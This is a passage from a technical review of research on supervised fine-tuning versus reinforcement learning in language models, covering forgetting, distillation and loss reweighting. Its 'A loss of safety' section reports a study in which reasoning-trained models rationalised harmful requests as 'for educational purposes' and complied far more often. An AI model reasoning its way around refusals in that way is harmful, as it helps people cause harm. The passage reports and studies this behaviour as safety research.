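SFT's best results in these studies relied on demonstrations from models already trained with RL. Lin and colleagues first trained Qwen3-8B with RL on each puzzle, then used its correct solutions as their reasoning demonstrations. In the study of matched rollouts, SFT equaled RL only when at least half of the solutions came from the RL-trained copy. When all the solutions came from Qwen3-14B, SFT left Qwen2.5-7B seven points behind RL and Qwen3-8B-Base nearly three points behind. Qwen3-32B, which wrote the verified mathematics solutions, had also been through RL at Alibaba. These experiments show what a model can learn from good demonstrations through SFT, but they don't show that the same results were possible without RL. In the study of matched rollouts, SFT didn't save computation either, since the researchers had to finish the RL run before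 they could collect the data.

*Rethinking Generalization in Reasoning SFT* compares SFT directly with GRPO by training Qwen3-14B-Base with each method on the same problems for 640 steps. SFT reached 66.0% on AIME 2024 and 63.3% on GPQA-Diamond, while the better of two GRPO runs reached 19.7% and 51.2%. Instruction-following scores were about equal. SFT used worked solutions from a larger reasoning model, while GRPO relied on what the base model could find by itself. The researchers did not match compute between the methods, and they say the result doesn't establish a general advantage for SFT.

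Still, the original claim was about what SFT does to a model, so it can't be defended by pointing to the source of the demonstrations. If the SFT loss made models memorize, it would do so whoever wrote the text. Two of the results don't depend on an RL-trained teacher. A search program produced the Sokoban moves, and varying the prompt was enough to raise Qwen's score with digits as names from 0% to 89%. The photograph labels came from a standard dataset, and removing the hard examples was enough to prevent most of the damage.

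### A loss of safety

Training on long reasoning also made models more likely to help with harmful requests. *Rethinking Generalization in Reasoning SFT* tested models on 300 harmful instructions from the HEx-PHI benchmark, with GPT-4.1 grading the final answers. Qwen3-14B-Base complied fully with 20.0% of the requests before training, 53.7% after SFT on verified mathematics solutions with long reasoning, and 23.3% after SFT on the same solutions without the reasoning. The problems and final solutions were identical in both datasets, so the increase came almost entirely from the reasoning.

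Before training, the model often gave a short refusal. Afterwards it tended to begin with a warning, reason that the request might be "for educational purposes", and then supply the details with some caveats. The researchers suggest that the model learned from mathematics to keep looking for ways around obstacles, and that it became less safe because it generalized this habit to its own refusals.

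To support this, they counted responses whose reasoning contained several phrases typical of such excuses. The share was 6.3% before training, 31.0% after SFT without reasoning and 67.3% after SFT with it, and it rose and fell with the compliance rate during training. The count is rough evidence, because a longer chain of thought is more likely to contain any given phrase. The model was a base model without dedicated safety training, so the result concerns whatever tendency to refuse it had picked up in pretraining. The paper reports no safety scores for the GRPO runs, so it is unclear whether RL on the same problems would have weakened refusals too.

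## Why does reinforcement learning disturb a model's earlier abilities less?

Transfer means that training on one task improves a model on other tasks. Forgetting means that training weakens abilities the model already had, as when a model gets better at mathematics but starts to comply with harmful requests. Benchmark scores often combine the two effects. When SFT on mathematics made a model worse at programming in the experiment by Huan and colleagues, the model may have learned some useful reasoning habits but lost more in programming skill. Studies of forgetting therefore test tasks that have little to do with the training. They also need to compare models that learned the new task equally well, since a model that had learned nothing would show no forgetting either.

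### Forgetting at equal performance on the new task

In *RL's Razor*, Shenfeld, Pari and Agrawal (2025) made this comparison on four tasks. They trained Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct separately on mathematics problems, chemistry questions and software tool use, and trained a 7-billion-parameter robot-control model to pick up a can. DeepSeek-R1 wrote the SFT demonstrations for mathematics, and GPT-4o wrote those for chemistry. For RL, the researchers rewarded only success and used no KL penalty. They then tested the language models on six unrelated benchmarks, including tests of general knowledge, common sense, instruction following and programming. They tested the robot on opening and closing drawers.

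A badly chosen learning rate can make either method look worse than it is, so the researchers trained dozens of models with different settings and compared each method's best trade-offs. As RL improved performance on the new task, scores on earlier tasks barely changed. SFT reached similar performance on the new task but lowered the earlier scores much more. The losses were worst when the new task was mathematics, where even small gains came with a sharp drop in earlier scores. In chemistry and tool use, most of the drop came as SFT approached its highest accuracy. SFT on the chemistry questions showed the same trade-off in larger models, with 7 and 14 billion parameters.

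The mathematics result may overstate the permanent damage from SFT, because training made only one or two passes over R1's long chains of thought. In *Rethinking Generalization in Reasoning SFT*, a model trained on long reasoning needed about four passes before it followed instructions as well as it had at the start.

### The nearest solution

Shenfeld and colleagues attribute the difference to how far each method moves the model. If answers 2 and 3 are both right in the three-answer example, where the starting probabilities are 0.6, 0.3 and 0.1, then any model that gives only those two answers is perfect. The perfect model nearest to the starting one keeps their original ratio of three to one, with probabilities of 0.75 for answer 2 and 0.25 for answer 3. Its KL divergence from the starting model is 0.92, compared with 1.20 for always giving answer 2 and 2.30 for always giving answer 3.

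Sampling answers from the starting model and discarding the wrong ones produces the distribution closest to the starting model's own that contains only correct answers. If training repeats this process, fitting the model to the remaining answers each time, it provably converges to the nearest perfect policy that the model can represent. SFT instead moves the model toward whatever mixture of answers the demonstrator uses, which may be far from the starting model's distribution.

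The proof assumes that the model fits the remaining answers fully in each round and that the set of possible policies has a simple mathematical form, which neural networks generally lack. An ordinary policy gradient step doesn't preserve the ratio. In this example, one step with a learning rate of 1 raises it from 3 to about 3.4. Over many steps, RL can therefore drift toward a few solutions, as Zhu and colleagues observed. But RL still starts from answers that the model already gives, while demonstrations can come from any source.

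Even correct demonstrations can pull a model away from its earlier behavior if they have a distinctive style. *Learning Style, Forgetting Semantics* (2026) proves this for a simple classifier that can express each correct class in several ways. SFT fits the demonstrator's preferences among those ways, which can shift the boundary between classes. Nothing in RL with exact updates favors one correct expression over another. In larger models, *How RL Reshapes LLM Reasoning* (2026) found that SFT on text from Qwen3-32B caused much broader forgetting in Gemma-3-12B than in Qwen3-14B-Base, whose style is presumably closer to the demonstrator's. The Qwen model trained with SFT even outscored the RL models on graduate-level science questions.

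Shenfeld and colleagues tested the distance explanation on a small network, because they needed many complete training runs and these would have taken too much compute with language models. The network judged whether a handwritten digit was even or odd, and they counted any digit of the right parity as a correct answer. It had also learned to recognize clothing, and they measured forgetting by its accuracy on that task. They trained it with RL and with SFT on several sets of correct labels.

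This digit experiment used a three-layer network. The KL divergence from the starting network, measured on the new task, accounted for 96% of the variation in forgetting ($R^2 = 0.96$), while the size of the change in the network's parameters accounted for only 34% to 58%, depending on the measure. In the language-model experiments, the KL divergence accounted for 71%, so the evidence there is weaker.

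The researchers then calculated the nearest perfect set of labels for each digit image and used it for SFT. The resulting network forgot even less than the one trained with RL. SFT on the outputs of an RL-trained network matched RL. At least in this small experiment, the SFT loss did not cause the forgetting, and well-chosen labels were enough to prevent it.

### Why the age of the data matters

In *Retaining by Doing*, Chen, Razin and colleagues (2026) compared SFT and RL on Llama 3 and Qwen2.5 models with 1 to 8 billion parameters. They trained each model on one of three tasks: instruction following, general knowledge, or the arithmetic game Countdown. For SFT, they used correct answers from the larger Llama-3.3-70B. They then tested each trained model on the other two tasks, a mathematics benchmark and two sets of safety tests. Each cell in the table gives the change on the trained task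 in percentage points, followed by the average change on the others. REINFORCE is a policy gradient method without an advantage estimate.

| Model | Trained task | SFT | REINFORCE | GRPO |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | Instructions | +25.2 / −27.8 | +17.8 / −7.7 | +18.4 / −3.4 |
| | Knowledge | +11.1 / −38.5 | +8.6 / +0.1 | +14.6 / +0.2 |
| | Countdown | +25.5 / −36.4 | +7.5 / +0.8 | +60.4 / +0.5 |
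| Qwen2.5 7B | Instructions | +24.2 / −5.6 | +5.7 / −2.9 | +17.0 / −0.2 |
| | Knowledge | +9.4 / −14.6 | +6.4 / +0.6 | +8.4 / −0.2 |
| | Countdown | +10.4 / −29.2 | +11.9 / +0.1 | +29.2 / +0.3 |

SFT learned more than GRPO in the instruction task, so part of its larger loss of earlier abilities there may be due to learning more. That can't explain the result on Countdown, where SFT learned less than half as much as GRPO and still lost about 30 points or more elsewhere.

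Some of these losses probably come from new habits that hide an ability without erasing it. After SFT on Countdown, the Llama model's win rate against GPT-4 on AlpacaEval, a test of ordinary chat, fell from 41.6% to zero, probably because the model had started to answer in the style of the game. Chen and colleagues cite earlier work in which a carefully chosen prompt or a little retraining brought back abilities that had seemed forgotten.

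This result is surprising because RL corresponds to reverse KL, which is mode seeking and so would usually be expected to cause more forgetting. The researchers tested this expectation in two simulations that used a bell-shaped curve to represent the model's knowledge. In the first, the policy had a single peak that matched the old knowledge and had to learn a new peak some distance away. As expected, reverse KL forgot more in this single-peak case. By the time each method had gained 0.9 of the possible overlap with the new peak, reverse KL had lost 0.70 of its overlap with the old one, and forward KL had lost 0.64.

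In the second simulation, the policy started with two peaks, one on the old knowledge and one partway to the new task. Reverse KL moved the second peak to the new task and left the first almost unchanged. Forward KL drew probability away from the old peak to cover the new samples, and lost 0.12 of the overlap. A lower learning rate prevented this loss, but forward KL then failed to learn the new peak. The researchers argue that language models resemble this simulation because their distributions already have many peaks. When they moved the new task further from the policy's second peak, reverse KL also began to forget. The simulation therefore suggests that RL preserves earlier abilities mainly when the model can already do something close to the new task.

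Further experiments tested which part of RL limits forgetting in real models. Removing the KL penalty from GRPO made little difference, except when Llama models learned to follow instructions. REINFORCE learned less than GRPO but also forgot little, so GRPO's advantage estimate was not essential either. The remaining difference from supervised fine-tuning was that in RL the model writes its own training text as it learns.

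The researchers tested this with SFT on the model's own correct answers. When all the answers came from the initial model, Qwen2.5-1.5B lost 14.0 points on the other tasks after training on general knowledge and 19.5 after training on Countdown, compared with 0.5 and 0.9 for GRPO. They then had the current model write new answers at the start of each pass and trained it on the correct ones. In tests with two Qwen models on the instruction and knowledge tasks, accuracy was about the same as or higher than with SFT on the larger model's answers, and there was little or no forgetting. SFT on answers saved from an RL run caused only slightly more forgetting than RL.

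The failure with the initial model's answers is hard to reconcile with a simple reading of *RL's Razor*. Correct answers sampled from the starting model are samples from the nearest perfect distribution, which produced the least forgetting in the digit experiment. The difference is probably that a digit has only ten possible labels, while five sampled answers cover a tiny part of what a language model could write. Repeated training on those five makes the model more likely to reproduce them. In the instruction task, the smaller Llama model moved about 20 times as far when trained on its own old answers as with GRPO, which fits this explanation. Fresh answers limit the problem because each new set reflects what the model currently does.

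### Doubts about KL divergence as the explanation

Chen and colleagues found a correlation of only 0.52 between forgetting and KL divergence from the initial model. GRPO on Countdown moved the 1-billion-parameter Llama model by a KL divergence of 70.6 without any loss on other tasks, while SFT on the model's own earlier answers to knowledge questions moved it by 39.3 and lowered its performance on other tasks by 34.6 points. KL divergence may still rank methods by forgetting within one task, but the same divergence evidently can accompany different amounts of forgetting in different tasks.

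Other researchers have found exceptions. In *Mechanistic origins of catastrophic forgetting* (2026), an RL-trained model kept more of its earlier ability than an SFT model despite a larger KL divergence. *Evolutionary Strategies lead to Catastrophic Forgetting in LLMs* (2026) reports no association between KL divergence and forgetting across its GRPO runs.

Luo, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *RL Forgets! Towards Continual Policy Optimization*, offer a reason. What matters for an old task is how much the model's behavior changes on that task, and a measurement on the new task is a good substitute only when the two are similar. They proved a limit on the loss:

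$$\text{change in old-task reward} \;\le\; B\sqrt{\tfrac{H}{2}\,\overline{\mathrm{KL}}_{\text{old}}}$$

Here $B$ is the range of possible rewards, $H$ is the maximum answer length in tokens, and $\overline{\mathrm{KL}}_{\text{old}}$ is the average KL divergence per token between the old and new policies on the old task. The guarantee is loose. With rewards from 0 to 1 and answers of up to 500 tokens, it rules out a loss of more than 10 points only if the divergence stays below 0.00004 per token.

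The same researchers trained image-reasoning models on five tasks in sequence, from medical questions to financial charts, and found that RL also caused forgetting. They chose recently published tasks because earlier studies had used datasets two to seven years older than the model. The model's pretraining data may have covered those datasets, which would make the abilities easier to keep. GRPO's usual KL penalty, which applies only to prompts from the current task, slowed learning without reducing forgetting.

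### On-policy distillation

The experiments so far changed the source of the text but still used a reward to select answers. On-policy distillation removes the reward and keeps the model's own samples. In each training step, the student writes a complete answer and the teacher scores it token by token. In the cheapest version, the weight on each token $y_t$ is

$$A_t = \log \pi_{\text{teacher}}(y_t \mid x, y_{<t}) - \log \pi_{\text{student}}(y_t \mid x, y_{<t})$$

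If the student gave a token a probability of 0.5 and the teacher gives it 0.1, the weight is −1.6. If the student gave it 0.2 and the teacher gives it 0.6, the weight is +1.1. Versions that use more compute compare the probabilities of all possible next tokens. The procedure doesn't check whether the final answer is right.

In *On-policy Distillation of Language Models*, Agarwal, Vieillard and colleagues (2023) adapted the idea from imitation learning to remedy exposure bias. They used a 3-billion-parameter T5 model to teach three students with 77 to 800 million parameters, all of which had already undergone SFT. Averaged over the students, their method's improvement on the starting model was 2.1 times that of earlier kinds of distillation in summarization, 1.7 times in translation and 1.9 times in arithmetic.

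Developers widely adopted on-policy distillation in 2025. The Qwen3 technical report compares it with RL on an 8-billion-parameter student that had already learned to imitate a teacher's answers and scored 55.0% on the 2024 AIME. RL raised the score to 67.6% in 17,920 GPU hours, while on-policy distillation raised it to 74.4% in 1,800. The GPU hours don't include training the teacher, which had itself been through RL.

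Thinking Machines Lab, an American AI company, reported similar savings in an October 2025 article. It estimated that on-policy distillation needed 9 to 30 times less computation than further SFT to reach about 70% on the AIME, depending on whether the computation used to write the demonstrations is included. The company also used the method to repair forgetting. After further training on internal company documents, Qwen3-8B's instruction-following score had fallen from 85% to 79%. On-policy distillation with the original model as the teacher raised it to 83%, and the model kept what it had learned from the documents.

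None of these comparisons isolates the effect of training on the student's own samples, because RL, SFT and on-policy distillation also differ in their training signals. In *On-Policy or Off-Policy Learning?*, Piskorz, Berthon and van der Schaar (2026) therefore used the teacher's full next-token probabilities as the target in every run and changed only whether the student or the teacher wrote the text. They distilled 8-billion-parameter Llama models into 1-billion-parameter students on medical, scientific and arithmetic tasks. They repeated the comparison for both directions of the KL divergence and for different learning rates, with three runs for each combination.

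Having the student write the training text did not consistently reduce forgetting. At the lower learning rate, average scores on seven unrelated benchmarks changed by at most 1.3 points, regardless of who wrote the text. At a rate five times as high, they fell by 11.2 to 14.0 points. In a separate test of several learning rates on Countdown, students trained on the teacher's text forgot slightly less than students trained on their own text in nearly every comparison. With forward KL, the lower rate reduced forgetting while accuracy on the new task stayed between 71% and 73%.

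This seems to contradict *Retaining by Doing*, where a low learning rate also reduced forgetting but prevented SFT from learning the task well. The results may differ because a teacher's full probabilities cover every plausible next token, while training on a demonstration treats one token as right and all others as wrong. The teachers also belonged to the same model family as the students, so their text was probably closer to the students' own output than typical demonstrations are. These two differences may let a student learn from text it did not generate, even at a low learning rate.

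The student's own samples did improve performance on harder versions of Countdown under both KL directions, although the advantage did not reliably last after further RL. In these experiments, the samples affected transfer more than forgetting.

### When own samples are not enough

In self-distillation, the teacher is a copy of the student that receives extra information in its prompt, such as a worked solution or feedback on an earlier attempt. *Self-Distillation Enables Continual Learning* (2026) found that training on the student's own samples worked better than training on text from the same teacher, and reduced forgetting without eliminating it. *Reinforcement Learning via Self-Distillation* (2026) reports a better balance between learning and forgetting than GRPO on a programming task. A model trained with SFT on the teacher's answers learned less and forgot more.

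Self-distillation's advantage over GRPO disappeared when training continued through several subjects. In *Denser ≠ Better*, Wang, Zhao and colleagues (2026) trained a model on mathematics, science, tool use and programming in turn. Self-distillation first raised the mathematics score from 32.7% to 56.4%, while GRPO raised it to 44.7%. By the end of the sequence, the self-distilled model's mathematics score had fallen to 34.4%, and its tool-use score was 9.9%, down from 48.9% before any training. A version of self-distillation whose teacher changed along with the student collapsed almost completely. The model trained with GRPO finished above the starting model in every category.

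Both methods used the model's own samples, so those samples can't explain the difference in forgetting. Self-distillation gives every token a target, including tokens that reflect only formatting or a habit of rechecking the same result. It changed the model more in each subject, and the changes added up. The researchers did not compare the methods at equal performance on each new task, so part of self-distillation's greater forgetting may result from its faster learning.

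On-policy distillation can also fail on a single task if the student never writes what the teacher would prefer. Zhang, Liao and colleagues (2026) calculated in *When Students Fail to Learn from Teachers* that one small update changes the probability $p$ of a sampled token in proportion to $|A_t|\,p(1-p)^2$, within a factor of two. For the same weight $|A_t|$, a token's probability changes roughly a hundred times less if it starts at 0.001 than if it starts at 0.3, and the less likely token is also rarely sampled.

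In their clearest example, the student and the teacher used different special tokens to mark the end of an answer. Training suppressed the student's token but rarely gave the student a chance to learn the teacher's. The student's answers grew longer and began to repeat themselves. The teacher's probabilities still stayed close to the student's, because the teacher also tended to repeat itself when continuing repetitive text. Making the end tokens match solved the problem. SFT on the teacher's answers before distillation also helps, because it makes the teacher's preferred tokens more likely to appear in the student's samples.

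It is also unclear how much students learn from the teacher. *Does On-Policy Distillation Really Distill?* (Ding and Zhang, 2026) compared the teacher's weight on each final answer from a 1.7-billion-parameter Qwen3 student with whether the answer was right. The weight didn't match the answer's correctness in 30.6% of cases with a 4-billion-parameter teacher and in 50.6% with a 235-billion-parameter one, which penalized nearly every answer. Yet the student improved about equally whether the researchers kept the mismatched cases, removed them or trained only on them.

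They then replaced the 4-billion-parameter teacher with a fixed penalty on the 20% of tokens to which the student had assigned the lowest probability. The student did as well on the AIME as with on-policy distillation. However, the researchers had switched off the student's reasoning mode, and its answers grew to about 12,000 tokens during training. The penalty may therefore have revived a way of reasoning the student already had, as penalties on wrong answers apparently did in Zhu and colleagues' work. Such a penalty is unlikely to replace a teacher when the student has to learn something new.

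A teacher model's guidance also seems to be more useful when the student is going wrong. In *Unmasking On-Policy Distillation*, Armandpour, Ilhan and colleagues (2026) estimated which change at each token would most increase the student's chance of success, and compared it with the change that distillation would make. The two agreed only weakly, but more closely in wrong answers than in right ones. For a 0.6-billion-parameter student on reading questions, agreement averaged 0.044 in wrong answers and 0.011 in right ones, where 1 is perfect agreement.

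### Own samples or the reward?

Most of RL's advantage over ordinary SFT in these experiments comes from training on the model's own recent samples. When SFT used fresh answers from the current model, nearly all the difference in forgetting disappeared. Penalties on wrong answers contributed little. In a further test on the chemistry questions, Shenfeld and colleagues rewarded the model's own correct answers and ignored its wrong ones, and the model forgot roughly as little as it did with GRPO. When they trained the model on fixed demonstrations and added penalties on another model's wrong answers, it forgot roughly as much as it did with SFT.

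The reward still matters. Fresh SFT needed it to decide which answers to keep, and a pass-or-fail reward treats all correct answers the same, whatever their wording or style. Self-distillation favors particular wording and style at every token, and over several subjects it caused much more forgetting than GRPO. Training on the model's own samples therefore protects earlier abilities best when the training signal leaves most of the model's habits unchanged.

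No experiment has measured exactly how much each cause contributes, and the contributions depend on what RL is compared with. Training on the model's own samples makes a large difference compared with SFT on another model's answers at a high learning rate, but almost none compared with distillation that uses the teacher's full probabilities and a low learning rate. Nearly all of this evidence comes from models with at most 8 billion parameters, trained briefly on one narrow task at a time. RL preserved earlier abilities less well when researchers trained models on several unfamiliar tasks in a row.

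## Is supervised fine-tuning mathematically a form of reinforcement learning?

SFT on fresh, correct answers from the current model caused almost as little forgetting as RL. This is less surprising given that the SFT gradient equals a policy gradient with an unusual reward, which the model earns only by reproducing the demonstration exactly. Researchers have used this equivalence to look for flaws in SFT, design new losses and propose a single algorithm for all of training. Others have asked why RL often works better if the two methods are so closely related.

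### The SFT gradient as a policy gradient

For a prompt $x$ with demonstration $y^*$, SFT changes the parameters in the direction that raises $\log \pi_\theta(y^* \mid x)$ fastest. This gradient is also a sum over all possible answers in which only the demonstration counts:

$$\nabla_\theta \log \pi_\theta(y^* \mid x) = \sum_y \mathbf{1}[y = y^*]\, \nabla_\theta \log \pi_\theta(y \mid x)$$

The term $\mathbf{1}[y = y^*]$ is 1 if $y$ is the demonstration and 0 otherwise. Multiplying and dividing each term by $\pi_\theta(y \mid x)$ leaves the sum unchanged but turns it into an average over the model's own rollouts:

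$$\nabla_\theta \log \pi_\theta(y^* \mid x) = \mathbb{E}_{y \sim \pi_\theta}\left[\frac{1}{\pi_\theta(y \mid x)}\, \mathbf{1}[y = y^*]\, \nabla_\theta \log \pi_\theta(y \mid x)\right]$$

This step, called importance sampling, gives a policy gradient with a reward of 1 for an exact match and an extra weight of $1/\pi_\theta$.

In the three-answer example, the model gave the right answer a probability of 0.3, and the expected RL step was −0.18, +0.21 and −0.03. Multiplying that step by 1/0.3, or about 3.3, gives the SFT step of −0.6, +0.7 and −0.1.

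The same result follows from calculus, because the gradient of $\log p$ is the gradient of $p$ divided by $p$. RL with an exact-match reward raises the probability of the demonstration, and SFT raises the logarithm of that probability. On a single prompt, the two differ only in step size, but across many prompts this changes how much each demonstration influences training, because RL makes its smallest updates on the demonstrations to which the model assigns the lowest probability.

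The equality holds for the average over all possible rollouts, but nobody could carry out SFT by sampling them. A model that gives each token of a 500-token demonstration a probability of 0.9 would reproduce the whole text about once in $10^{23}$ attempts. The exact-match reward also differs from any reward developers would choose for RL, because it gives no credit for a correct answer worded differently.

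### Dynamic Fine-Tuning

Wu, Zhou and colleagues (2025), in *On the Generalization of SFT*, derived this identity and blamed the weight $1/\pi_\theta$ for SFT's weaker generalization. When a demonstration is very unlikely, the weight becomes enormous. They argue that this causes excessively large updates, unstable training and overfitting to rare examples. Their remedy, Dynamic Fine-Tuning (DFT), cancels the weight by multiplying the loss on each token by that token's probability:

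$$L_{\text{DFT}}(\theta) = -\sum_{t=1}^{T} \mathrm{sg}\left[\pi_\theta(y^*_t \mid x, y^*_{<t})\right] \log \pi_\theta(y^*_t \mid x, y^*_{<t})$$

The symbol sg, for "stop gradient", means that training treats the bracketed probability as a fixed number. With this one-line code change, training maximizes the probability of each demonstrated token instead of its log-probability. In the three-answer example, where each answer is a single choice, DFT multiplies the SFT step by 0.3, which reproduces the expected RL step.

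The researchers trained five models on 100,000 worked solutions from NuminaMath-CoT, a public mathematics dataset. The table shows accuracy in percent, averaged over five mathematics benchmarks with 16 attempts at each problem.

| Model | Before training | SFT | DFT |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.2-3B | 1.2 | 3.2 | 4.7 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 1.0 | 6.3 | 11.0 |
| DeepSeekMath-7B | 2.6 | 9.8 | 18.2 |
| Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B | 15.9 | 18.0 | 31.6 |
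| Qwen2.5-Math-7B | 21.3 | 23.6 | 37.2 |

DFT beat SFT on every model and at each of the four learning rates tested. SFT sometimes lowered accuracy on the harder benchmarks. For example, SFT lowered Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B's accuracy on a set of olympiad problems from 15.9% to 12.6%, while DFT raised it to 27.1%.

Some of the improvement on the Qwen models may come from abilities they already had. The 7B model scored 40.1% on MATH-500, a set of 500 problems from the MATH dataset, before DFT and 68.2% after it. But Zhu, Xia and colleagues, who trained the same model on its wrong answers, measured 63.2% on MATH before their own training. The two studies used different test settings, so part of the gain Wu and colleagues report may come from the model learning to answer well in their format.

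Better data and longer training helped ordinary SFT nearly as much as the new loss did. When Wu and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B for three passes on solutions by DeepSeek-R1, its average score rose to 29.2% with SFT and 38.2% with DFT. The SFT score was 11 points higher than with the original data, where switching to DFT had added 14 points.

The researchers also tried DFT on the model's own answers. They sampled four answers to each of 100,000 questions from Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B and kept about 140,000 correct ones. Ordinary SFT on these answers averaged 24.0% and DFT averaged 35.4%, compared with 32.0% for GRPO. DFT used only correct answers sampled before training began, without the fresh rollouts or negative signal that GRPO used.

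### Does the inverse probability cause the problem?

The weight $1/\pi_\theta$ has no upper limit, but the SFT update to a demonstrated token's logit does. The gradient of the log-likelihood with respect to that logit is one minus the token's probability, so it cannot exceed 1. DFT multiplies this gradient by the token's probability.

| Probability of the demonstrated token | Weight $1/\pi$ | Push in SFT | Push in DFT |
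|---|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | 1.1 | 0.10 | 0.09 |
| 0.5 | 2 | 0.50 | 0.25 |
| 0.1 | 10 | 0.90 | 0.09 |
| 0.01 | 100 | 0.99 | 0.01 |
| 0.001 | 1,000 | 1.00 | 0.001 |

The large weight does no harm because it applies so rarely. A token with a probability of 0.001 would receive a weight of 1,000 but appear in only one rollout out of 1,000, so the two factors cancel. *Aligning LLMs with Biomedical Knowledge using Balanced Fine-Tuning*, a 2025 paper that proposes a variant of DFT, makes this point. Estimating the SFT gradient by sampling rollouts would be extremely noisy, but SFT avoids this noise by computing the gradient directly from the demonstration. *Stabilizing Policy Optimization via Logits Convexity* (2026) shows that the updates also become smaller as the model learns the demonstrations.

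One of Wu and colleagues' experiments also counts against their explanation. The identity concerns the probability of a whole answer, so the fix it implies is to multiply the loss by that probability. When they did this with Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B, the average score was 15.8%, about the same as before training, because the probability of a long answer is so close to zero that the model learns almost nothing. DFT works only when it treats each token separately. In RL terms, this rewards the model for choosing the next word of someone else's text, which is a different task from writing its own answer.

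A simpler explanation is that DFT learns less from text the model finds unlikely. It learns most from tokens with a probability of 0.5 and almost nothing from those below 0.01. After DFT, the least likely tokens in the training set were mostly punctuation and common words such as "the" and "let". Much of what DFT doesn't learn is therefore the demonstrator's phrasing, which has little to do with solving the problem. Wu and colleagues compare the method to earlier work that avoids fitting noisy demonstrations. DFT also resembles the experiments by Lu and colleagues in which SFT on photographs generalized better without the hardest examples.

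An unlikely token can also carry new information. *Rethinking Token Reweighting for SFT* (Li, He and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes two cases. The model may spread its probability over many tokens, in which case the demonstration adds information, or it may put most of its probability on a sensible alternative, in which case the demonstration is noise or a matter of taste. The demonstrated token's probability is low in both cases, so it isn't enough to distinguish them. SFT makes a large update either way, and DFT makes a small one.

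DFT can do worse than SFT when a model has to learn facts. On Natural Questions, a set of factual questions that people typed into a search engine, SFT raised accuracy from 31.2% to 36.6%, while DFT lowered it to 30.1%. *Anchored Supervised Fine-Tuning* (Zhu, Su and colleagues, 2025) reports a similar effect for Llama 2 7B trained on 10,000 medical exam questions. Its average on three medical tests was 31.4% before training, 33.4% after SFT and 29.2% after DFT. But with 100,000 questions, DFT reached 38.1% and SFT 35.7%, so more data can make up for DFT's small updates.

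*Beyond Log Likelihood* (Li, Qiu and colleagues, 2025) compared a range of such losses on eight models and 27 benchmarks. Losses that give less weight to unlikely tokens did better where the model was already strong, and ordinary SFT did better where it was weak. In between, no loss was consistently best. This pattern fits the simpler explanation, because a token that a strong model rates as unlikely is often a flaw in the demonstration, whereas a weak model gives low probability mostly to what it has yet to learn.

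Viewing SFT as RL doesn't determine which correction to make, either. *GFT* (2026) starts from the same identity but reduces the weight only for tokens with low probability. *Online Self-Weighted Fine-Tuning* (2026) observes that SFT has no baseline, and subtracts the model's current chance of success from the reward of 1. This multiplies the SFT update by 0.1 for a prompt the model gets right 90% of the time, and by 0.9 for one it gets right 10% of the time. The method therefore gives more weight to prompts the model usually fails, unlike DFT, which gives more weight to tokens the model already assigns high probability.

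### SFT as a lower bound on the RL objective

*Supervised Fine Tuning on Curated Data is Reinforcement Learning* (Qin and Springenberg, 2025) connects the two methods through their objectives instead of their gradients. Suppose developers collect demonstrations from a source such as human writers or an older model, and keep only those that pass a check. SFT on the remaining demonstrations raises a lower bound on the expected reward.

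The proof uses the fact that $u \ge 1 + \log u$ for every positive number $u$, with equality only at $u = 1$. Let the reward be 1 for a correct answer and 0 otherwise, and assume that $q$ can produce every answer the model can. Leaving out the prompt, we can write the expected reward as an average over $q$ and apply the inequality to the ratio $u = \pi_\theta(y)/q(y)$:

$$J(\theta) = \mathbb{E}_{y \sim q}\left[r(y)\,\frac{\pi_\theta(y)}{q(y)}\right] \;\ge\; \mathbb{E}_{y \sim q}\left[r(y)\left(1 + \log \frac{\pi_\theta(y)}{q(y)}\right)\right]$$

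Training can change only one part of the right-hand side, the average of $r(y) \log \pi_\theta(y)$. This is the SFT loss on the correct answers, apart from its sign and a constant factor. Lowering the SFT loss therefore raises a lower bound on the expected reward.

The bound is exact when the model gives correct answers the same probabilities as the data source does, and it loosens as the two sets of probabilities diverge. *Proximal Supervised Fine-Tuning* (2025) describes this loosening as the weakness that Qin and Springenberg set out to fix. In the three-answer example, let $q$ be the starting model and let only answer 2 be right. At the start, both the expected reward and the bound are 0.3. When the probability of answer 2 rises to 0.9, the expected reward is 0.9 but the bound is only 0.63.

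With one right answer, the bound's looseness matters little, because the reward and the bound both reach their maximum when the model always gives that answer. If answers 2 and 3 are both right, a model that always gives answer 2 gets the full reward, but the bound falls to minus infinity because the model never gives answer 3.

For long answers, the bound on the model's success rate is often too low to be informative. If all the demonstrations are correct, it simplifies to one minus the forward KL divergence between the demonstrators and the model. A divergence of 0.01 per token adds up to 5 over 500 tokens, which makes the bound −4. The model may still succeed often, since most differences in wording don't affect whether an answer is correct.

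Whenever the current model generates a new set of answers, the bound becomes exact again and its gradient equals the RL gradient. SFT on the correct answers in that set therefore takes the same first step as RL, but the two methods diverge after several updates on the same answers. Le Roux and colleagues note that without negative examples, training keeps the model close to the source of its data, which limits progress until the model generates new answers.

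Qin and Springenberg tighten the bound without new samples by giving more weight to demonstrations that are more likely under the current model than under the data source. They report 66.7% on the 2024 AIME with this method, importance-weighted SFT. Wu and colleagues compared it with DFT on their five models. DFT scored 1.3 to 4.2 points higher on four of them, and importance-weighted SFT scored 2.5 points higher on Qwen2.5-Math-7B. Importance-weighted SFT takes somewhat more compute because it needs the probability of each demonstration under a reference model.

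Zhu, Su and colleagues proved that DFT also corresponds to a tighter bound than ordinary SFT, as long as the demonstrations differ in probability. But the weights create a feedback loop in which likely demonstrations get more weight, become more likely still, and gradually crowd out the others. To limit this drift, the researchers added a KL penalty that keeps the model near its starting point. On the medical tests with 10,000 questions, this raised the average from 29.2% with DFT alone to 42.0%. In mathematics the effect was smaller, from −0.5 to +4.5 points depending on the amount of data.

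### One formula for many methods

Lv, Zuo and colleagues (2025), in *Towards a Unified View of Large Language Model Post-Training*, fit SFT and the main RL methods into one formula, which they call the unified policy gradient estimator. They begin with an objective that rewards success and penalizes distance from the demonstrations:

$$J_\lambda(\theta) = \mathbb{E}_{y \sim \pi_\theta}\left[r(x,y)\right] - \lambda\, \mathrm{KL}\left(\pi_{\text{demo}} \,\|\, \pi_\theta\right)$$

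Its gradient is the policy gradient plus $\lambda$ times the SFT gradient. The researchers then rewrite each method's update as a product of four parts:

$$\text{update} = \text{mask} \times \frac{1}{\pi_{\text{ref}}} \times \hat{A} \times \nabla_\theta \pi_\theta$$

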